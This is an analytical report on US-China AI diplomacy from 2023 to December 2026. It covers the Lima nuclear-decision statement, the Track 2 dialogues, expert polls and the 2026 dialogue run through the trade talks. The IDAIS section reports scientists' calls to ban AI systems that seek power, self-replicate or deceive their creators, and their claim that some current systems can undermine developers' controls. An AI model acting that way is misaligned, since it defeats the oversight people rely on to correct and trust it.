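| What did each side want? | The United States wanted to discuss extreme risks. China wanted relief from export controls and a leading role for the UN. | The United States wanted a public promise on launch decisions. China probably wanted stable relations during the handover to Trump. |
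| Who could carry it out? | The delegates could exchange views but could not change chip policy or commit the military. | The two presidents, who control their countries' nuclear weapons |
| What had to be disclosed? | How each country assesses and manages AI risks | Nothing |
| What happened when relations soured? | The second round never took place. | The statement needed no meetings, so there was nothing to suspend. |

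The narrow subject helped, since nobody could easily turn a sentence about launch decisions into an argument about chips. The promise also required neither country to disclose anything, and it applied equally to both. These features probably made agreement possible, but they cannot explain why it came a year later, because the promise would have had the same features at Woodside in 2023, when China said no.

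Attention from the top is a better explanation, though Biden and Xi had also met at Woodside. The difference at Lima was that Sullivan and Wang had had a year to work on the text. Wang runs the Party's foreign affairs office and could take a draft to Xi, while Yang was several levels below him. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* also describes private talks in which American and Chinese experts had reached the same conclusion about nuclear decisions. Chinese officials could therefore have known that some of their own specialists found the idea acceptable.

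Biden's departure may explain the timing. He had two months left in office, so he could not use the sentence to press China for further nuclear talks. Xi was already looking to the next administration, and spoke of a "steady transition" and of working with Biden's successor in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). A small agreement let Xi appear responsible before Trump took over. But a departing president is a poor partner, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurances that Trump would carry the agreement forward. This mattered less than usual because the agreement required so little. A chip deal or a programme of joint testing would have needed the next administration's support from the start.

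Two outcomes are too few to determine how much each factor mattered. Dated drafts could show whether China accepted the final wording before the election. If it did, the defeat of Biden's party had little influence on that decision, and the year of senior talks is the more convincing explanation.

### Did the statement change anything?

Brookings is sceptical, arguing that the two governments negotiated only the announcement, not the restraint itself. On this view, the United States spent a year persuading China to announce restraint it was going to exercise anyway. Sullivan himself told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that either military changed a system, a procedure or a training manual as a result of the statement.

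Sullivan's reply is that the danger was longer-term. He says two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and now they had agreed on something. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* took the statement as a sign that the two governments had been holding much deeper talks than outsiders had guessed. That may be too generous, since they could have spent most of a year of talks on whether to publish one sentence. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the statement the most significant advance from the AI talks, but described the results of those talks as modest.

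The sceptics are probably right that the statement had little effect on the weapons themselves, but it may have had more effect on diplomacy. Before Lima, a Chinese official who raised AI and nuclear weapons with Americans risked going beyond his government's position, but afterwards he could quote Xi. An American official gained less from the statement, because his government had held the same position since 2022 and a new president did not have to repeat what Biden had said.

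## Unofficial dialogues and what experts rate as feasible

By April 2024, seven months before the Lima statement, a private group of American and Chinese experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in such Track 2 dialogues can try out ideas that officials are not ready to discuss. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 of these dialogues between China and the West. Two of them, one on military AI and one among leading computer scientists, have a fairly full public record.

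### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing held their first dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later took over the American team. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have funded the work. The teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

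Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained its methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a recorded discussion among participants. The teams published nothing for the first few years. They made time for dinners and private conversations, which helped when the pandemic moved the meetings online. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considered the memos among the teams' most useful work, because a government that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers may neglect safety to keep up.

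Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote fictional crises for the teams to discuss, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Americans and Chinese took turns supplying the scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each group feared most. When the teams met in person, they also played games with Americans and Chinese on the same side.

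The teams also found they were using the same words differently, so they set up a working group on terms. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", according to Brookings. The glossary came out that August. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes it as two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. The teams did not look for shared definitions that both could tolerate. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said the teams took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

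Parallel definitions help readers avoid misunderstandings, but they can also make a deal harder to reach. The 1998 maritime agreement and the letter that ended the EP-3 crisis both contained phrases that each government could read in its own way. Officials might have found those phrases harder to agree to if a glossary had defined them precisely. Definitions are therefore most useful for messages that someone must understand quickly, such as an incident warning, and less useful for a statement of principles.

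In a joint publication that CISS posted in November 2025, members of both teams discussed how to decide which military AI dangers to address first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson pointed out that the usual method of multiplying an event's probability by the harm it would do fails here because nobody can estimate the probability. She suggested counting the foreseeable ways each kind of system could cause a crisis, or starting with the systems closest to deployment. Kahl offered eight possible measures, including agreed checks on voice and text so that nobody could use AI to fake a call between the two governments.

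The Chinese replies gave more weight to politics. Sun Chenghao proposed logs of AI errors and warned that "human control" often means little more than formal approval. But he also argued that no technical scheme would last without political trust. Xiao (2025) wrote that the two countries must first escape the security dilemma, in which each one's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Chinese officials had made a similar argument about nuclear talks.

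The teams also disagreed about the future of AI. In the January 2025 discussion, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Dong Ting of CISS attributed Chinese scepticism partly to a philosophical tradition that values learning from experience and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to make money quickly. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about AGI among themselves, so an American should not assume that one sceptic represents China's view. The disagreement matters because a government that doubts AGI is coming will offer little in return for limits on it.

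### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from companies that develop AI, according to the organisers' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports on the fifth and latest meeting.

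| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers |
| London | 2026 | Loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI |

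In Beijing the scientists called for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Shanghai they said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the verification.

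The Venice statement goes furthest in proposing institutions. Under its safety assurance framework, developers would have to show their own government that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also lists independent audits and verification of safety claims. China could probably implement the domestic reporting requirement, since its companies already file algorithms and security assessments with the cyberspace regulator. Independent audits are less likely, for the reasons given at the start about Chinese regulators and the Party.

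Several signatories have ties to China's government or its AI industry. Fu Ying, who helped launch the Brookings dialogue, signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese AI developers, signed in Beijing. The organisers list only one signatory from the leading American developers, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. All of them signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their companies to anything.

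The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The organisers say the officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm. During the Shanghai meeting, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts who had come for a large AI conference. Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* mentions further private meetings between Hinton and people in China. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States.

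Through this kind of access, the scientists may have changed how China's leaders talk about AI risk without changing their priorities. Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech at the same conference in July 2026, apparently for the first time. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* questions whether he meant what safety researchers mean, which is a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement.

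### Did these talks put AI on the 2023 summit agenda?

In May 2024, while officials met in Geneva, another Track 2 group met in Thailand. An American participant, a former senior official who asked not to be named, told DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that AI probably would not have been among the seven results Biden and Xi announced at Woodside without such dialogues. The participant argued that officials have to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to their leaders. DefenseScoop does not name the series, but it already existed when someone proposed AI as a topic in about 2018, so it was probably not the Brookings dialogue.

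This group also used invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, a weapon hit an aircraft and killed the pilot because an algorithm had failed. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe a country's claim that the strike was an accident unless that country had kept good records of how it tested the weapon. They also accepted that neither government would let the other lead an investigation into its own military, so they worked on standards that each country could apply when it investigated itself.

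The American members met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official said good Track 2 participants "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese participants did the same. Ideas could plausibly have reached both governments this way.

But AI could have reached the agenda without them. ChatGPT had made AI famous a year earlier. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, discussed AI risks with Xi in 2023, and both governments signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit two weeks before Woodside. The former official had also spent years on these talks, and so had a personal interest in whether they mattered. The presidents did not take up everything the experts worked on, either. The Thailand group had spent years on a voluntary code for autonomous weapons, which was not among the results at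 Woodside.

To test the claim, a historian would need the papers in which each government first proposed AI as a summit topic, with dates and sources. The next best evidence would be interviews with officials who drafted the agenda but took no part in Track 2. Chinese records would matter most, because American officials had many other reasons to raise AI.

The record is somewhat better for the Lima statement. Kahl said he was proud that the two presidents had endorsed a principle his dialogue had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, went further and credited the glossary. That is unlikely, because officials had already been negotiating the sentence for most of a year when the glossary appeared. Agreement among experts was not enough by itself either, since China still held back in Geneva a month after Brookings announced that agreement.

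*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also credits the Brookings dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks. That is plausible, though the experts did not settle the agenda dispute that spoiled them.

### Who is in the room

When a journalist asked the Brookings panel in January 2025 how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while her side was still waiting for similar documents from China.

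An American scholar can criticise Washington at these meetings and in the newspapers the next day, but a Chinese scholar at a state university takes a much greater risk by contradicting the leadership. So if a Chinese participant suggests something new, the Americans may not know whether somebody in Beijing has approved it or it is only a personal idea. A joke can cause the same problem. In the series that met in Thailand, a Chinese participant once proposed a safety level of 75 per cent for weapons and put the cost of failure at "one dead American". The former official still did not know whether he had been joking.

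Both sides assume that what they say in these meetings will be passed on. The same former official expected somebody at every meeting to be collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because an intelligence report would get the message to Beijing faster. But governments can also use talks to look for weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that official AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese security officials who read it a good reason not to send knowledgeable people to the talks.

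Most of the people who would have to carry out an agreement do not take part in the dialogue. Retired officers attend, but serving commanders generally do not. The Brookings team has drawn on people who served under Biden, who may find it harder to reach the Trump White House. Xiao can call on nearly 30 Chinese experts, which gives the Chinese side continuity, but she said each new round of American sanctions made discussion more difficult. The dialogue kept meeting anyway, unlike the official channels.

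### What the documents have in common

Researchers have also looked for common ground in public documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and company papers presenting new models. Thirteen of the Chinese documents and three of the American ones came from companies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own people.

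The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages, categorizing each by the risk or kind of governance it discussed. They adapted the categories from AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy. They then graded the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with clear differences, and weak if the countries mostly understood or stressed different things. Two of the researchers graded the overlaps separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not measure how consistently different people marked the same text, so another team might have reached somewhat different grades.

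| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing officials, companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
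| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors such as terrorists. They suggested that standards bodies work on the reliability of commercial products, that companies cooperate on labelling AI-generated content, and that Track 2 groups discuss model registration and the use of AI to evaluate other AI. Dangerous capabilities had only moderate overlap, so the researchers were also judging which topics were important enough for governments to discuss.

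The United States and China can overlap on a topic but approach it very differently. In American documents, the question was how much an AI model would add to a terrorist's ability to make a chemical weapon, beyond what is already on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed the words from a later one. The two countries also meant different things by outside audits. American companies promised independent testing, while in Chinese texts using a third party was one option for a company that could not do the work itself.

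Even a perfect match between American and Chinese documents would not show that either government was willing to sign an agreement. Both want reliable AI, but each can pursue it without the other. Negotiators also cannot learn from a regulation what a government would give up for an agreement, or whether its security services would object. A later administration may also revoke a document. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has revoked. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in 2025, covers several dangers that earlier Chinese texts barely mentioned. Policy changes in both countries have therefore altered their common ground since 2024.

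Weak overlap does not rule out a deal either. Disclosure was in the group with the least overlap, yet the two governments have since agreed to set up the AI incident channel. Siddiqui and colleagues say that common ground does not necessarily show where talks would be most valuable.

### The Kimmel poll

Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways such dialogues fail, and value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

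Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above the midpoint for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that most of the world's computer systems depend on. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led. He lists them in this order:

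1. Reducing the risk that current or near-future models help someone to use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
2. Biosecurity controls on models
3. Risks from non-state actors
4. Nuclear risk

Fixing open-source software is not among the leading proposals, although the former officials thought it feasible, presumably because they or the Track 2 group considered it less valuable. It may also be harder than it sounds. Kimmel notes that it would need close cooperation, and each government would have to trust the other not to exploit a flaw before the repair was ready. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days, and American officials suspect that this requirement helps Chinese hackers.

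Kimmel's poll is weak evidence about experts in general, because it had only thirteen respondents, whom he found among his own contacts and through referrals. With seven raters, one person changing a 2 to a 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, which might push a topic over the halfway mark. The poll is better evidence that experienced negotiators and AI safety specialists see the same topics differently, because the difference ran in the same direction on nearly all of them. That pattern could still reflect which negotiators and specialists Kimmel knows.

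There are good reasons to expect such a gap, though. Negotiators remember how long approval takes and how easily an unrelated dispute can stop a meeting. Track 2 participants spend their time with Chinese experts who have chosen to discuss AI safety and who do not need the security services' approval. People who believe a danger is urgent may also find it hard to accept that governments will do nothing about it. So far, the negotiators have been more accurate about timing. The promise on AI and nuclear weapons, for example, took a year longer than experts had expected. But the negotiators became pessimistic when AI seemed less dangerous, and serious incidents could make both governments more willing to cooperate than past experience suggests.

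The larger problem is that all seven former officials were American. They know what Washington might approve but can only guess what Beijing would, even if they guess better than most. A topic might score badly because they thought Beijing would refuse it or because they thought Congress would. The single rating also combines the feasibility of accepting a measure, carrying it out and keeping to it.

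Nobody seems to have asked retired Chinese officials about the same twelve topics. The closest substitute is what Chinese scholars wrote around Trump's visit in May 2026. AI Safety in China collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, with a warning that these were not official positions. Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow topics, such as exchanges on safety testing, scenario-based exercises, and communication about incidents. Sun wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the promise on nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, as long as China did not have to submit to reviews "defined unilaterally by the US".

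These scholars share the American panel's interest in nuclear risk and in keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. None of them proposed that the two countries repair open-source software together, and Cai warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. Joint software repair, one of the two topics the former American officials considered most feasible, may therefore have no obvious supporter in China.

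## The official AI dialogue of 2026

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments took up two of the topics that Chinese scholars had recommended in May, exchanges on safety testing and warnings about AI incidents. By early December their presidents had met three times, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, but officials had publicly confirmed only one working exchange on AI.

### From Beijing to Washington

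Trump and Xi agreed in May to start the dialogue, and their negotiators first held it on Sunday 20 September in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for the eighth round of their trade talks. AI seems to have been a small part of the day. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a Xinhua report, covers AI in one short sentence, after the trade issues.

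Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng led the dialogue themselves, according to China Central Television's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). In the same round, they discussed tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and a longer trade truce.

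Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a fact sheet, and China's foreign ministry an eight-point list of what the presidents had agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the American text, and the Indian newspaper Mint summarises the Chinese one. The Chinese names in the table follow China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026).

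| September 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

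The US and Chinese accounts give the dialogue different names but otherwise match far more closely than their accounts of the Geneva talks did, so officials presumably agreed on the wording beforehand. However, only China announced the memorandum on military crises.

The two governments also agreed on little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says they had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, which is weaker wording than either government used. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

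### One dialogue, two names

Trump told reporters that he objects to the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the talks, he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" his alternative. The White House fact sheet presented this impression as an agreement between the two leaders.

Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that account. Its foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. It added that AI was still developing and that everyone could discuss the question and seek consensus, implying that there was none yet. The ministry kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

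The two names could coexist because the governments published separate statements and didn't have to agree on one name. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had come round to his term, and Chinese officials could keep the term used throughout China's regulations, plans and safety standards. Neither name changed what either government had to do, so neither lost anything by disagreeing. American diplomats used a similar device on a much more consequential issue in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States acknowledged, without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China.

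Trump's term "superintelligence" (SI) could still cause confusion in the incident channel. Researchers usually reserve the word for a future system that far surpasses people at almost everything, so a Chinese engineer who received a rule about "SI incidents" might reasonably conclude that it did not cover today's models. One line stating that both governments' terms refer to the same systems would prevent this, and Beijing could accept it without adopting Trump's vocabulary.

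### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

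Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview, each implying a different rule. He said that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a port, and AI-guided drones then choose their own targets inside it. The attack complies with the last rule, because a person ordered it, but breaks the first, because nobody approved each choice of target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech account, raises the same question of whether humans would approve each strike or only the whole operation, and notes that the Trump administration has not answered it.

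China's account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to be "always under human control".

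Neither government put Bessent's version in writing after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Korea Times lists United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts as subjects of the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin in Shenzhen, but it does not list AI. No joint text therefore confirms that Xi accepted a rule for military AI, and none defines a "major" action or human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

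Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), but no joint text supports this claim. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not say what the guardrails or regulations were, and the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

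The Lima statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. Only Americans have described the Shenzhen understanding, which may cover most of what a military does. Bessent probably had some basis for his account, since Xi favours human control in general and would have risked little by making the promise in a private conversation. In the Chinese system, though, publication matters more than the conversation. A Chinese diplomat can quote the Lima sentence to colleagues in the PLA, but can hardly quote what an American treasury secretary said on television.

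Bessent doesn't command anyone who would have to carry out the promise either, and the Pentagon planned to expand the military's use of AI and drones. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to do this, Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgement and accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than an opponent. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

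### The round due in November

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was not the working round they had promised in September. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin, appeared five days after the meeting with a caption that still put the next dialogue in November.

One report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the exact date of a round. According to the report, the two governments had formally confirmed the round and were discussing its agenda and participants through the trade mechanism, but it does not name an official who confirmed the date. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, who attended or what it produced.

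A week has passed without a report of the November round. Xinhua reported the September AI exchange within a day, so it is more likely that the officials postponed the round, or that UDN had the date wrong, than that they met quietly. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

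Both sides had said what they wanted from the round. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He warned his audience not to underestimate how far the two countries' interests differ.

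The fullest Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries its list:

- The two sides should agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control.
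- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.
- They should give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard.

Both agendas include incident warnings, but the Chinese commentator wanted deadlines and consequences for missing them, while the American negotiator spoke of best practices, a reversal of the usual roles. The Chinese demand comes from a media commentary, not a government position, and Chinese officials might retreat from it if asked to report on a Chinese company. It is still evidence against the idea that Beijing always prefers broad principles to precise duties. The presidents had already agreed on the principles in September.

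Yuyuan Tantian also looked for partners outside Washington. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could build trust and a framework first if the federal government moved slowly. California can regulate the companies that develop AI there, but it cannot commit the United States to warning China.

### Putting AI in the trade talks

The trade negotiators have authority that the diplomats in Geneva lacked. As a vice-premier, He Lifeng can give orders to the planning commission and the industry ministry, which the foreign ministry cannot do. His authority over the cyberspace regulator is less certain, and he has none over the PLA. Bessent can take a proposal straight to Trump.

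Trade talks also have deadlines. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027, so the two teams have to keep meeting if they want to extend or replace it. Unlike the Geneva channel, these talks give them regular chances to discuss AI without arranging a separate summit or trip.

The same arrangement exposes AI to every quarrel over tariffs and chips. November provided several.

| Date | AI dialogue and summits | Trade and chips |
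|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent sets out his agenda for the dialogue | |
| 13 November | | The new Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video |
| 16 November | | The United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| 17 November | | China threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| 24 November | | China extends by two months its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States |
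| 25 November | | The United States announces a planned tariff of 20 per cent on China |
| 27 November | The date UDN gave for the next round | |
| 30 November | | American agencies warn companies about the risks of doing business in China |
| 1 December | | China's commerce ministry condemns the chip rules and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups |

The rules of 16 November deal with a gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in a data centre in another country, and the Commerce Department wants to stop that. Rented chips may matter more to a Chinese AI developer than the ones it can buy. Bessent said that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get a licence for was Nvidia's H200, and that they had ordered few of them. If he is right, an American offer to sell more H200s would win few concessions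 from China in an AI negotiation, and an offer of access to better chips abroad would win more.

In 2024 American officials could tell the Chinese that AI talks were not the place to discuss export controls. That is harder to say in a trade negotiation. Bessent cannot decide on export controls alone, because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. He had disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those rules, though he played this down after Shenzhen. In Congress, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about how banned chips had reached China, and told him they did not believe his answers, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). Any president would find it hard to loosen the chip rules after such a hearing, whatever China offered on safety.

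The negotiators' institutions are parties to the dispute. Bessent's Treasury Department has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry, which announced the first AI dialogue in September, attacked those sanctions and the chip rules on 1 December, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Its spokesman He Yadong, who had told reporters about the AI exchange, also responded to the tariff announcement on 26 November, saying that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

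So far China has not openly used the AI dialogue as one of those measures. It went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the chip rules and left chips out of its readout. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this was unsurprising, because Beijing was concentrating on the overall direction of relations. But Shenzhen was an easy test, because Xi was the host and wanted a successful summit, so cancelling his meeting with Trump would have hurt him too. Postponing a working round on AI would hurt him much less. The planned tariff came two days before the date that UDN reported. Nothing published connects the two, but a dialogue held by trade negotiators would be an obvious thing to delay during a tariff dispute.

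A trade concession is unlikely to win over opponents of an AI agreement. Farmers and exporters gain from lower tariffs, while the objections to disclosure come from security agencies and companies in both countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected the two sides to start with agriculture because AI and chips were harder. That order makes sense for building trust, but it delays the AI talks.

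Trade officials also lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI incident, and they may not be reachable at night. So although the trade channel is a good place to get a short agreement approved, it is poorly suited to operating one. Sun Chenghao made the related point to The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that the presidents no longer have to step into every dispute.

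### No slowdown in either capital

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump ruled out slowing American AI. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. He put the American lead at a year to eighteen months, and said some people thought it was two years. "I'm not looking to open it up," he added, according to CBS News. Before the visit, he had described China's position differently, writing that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

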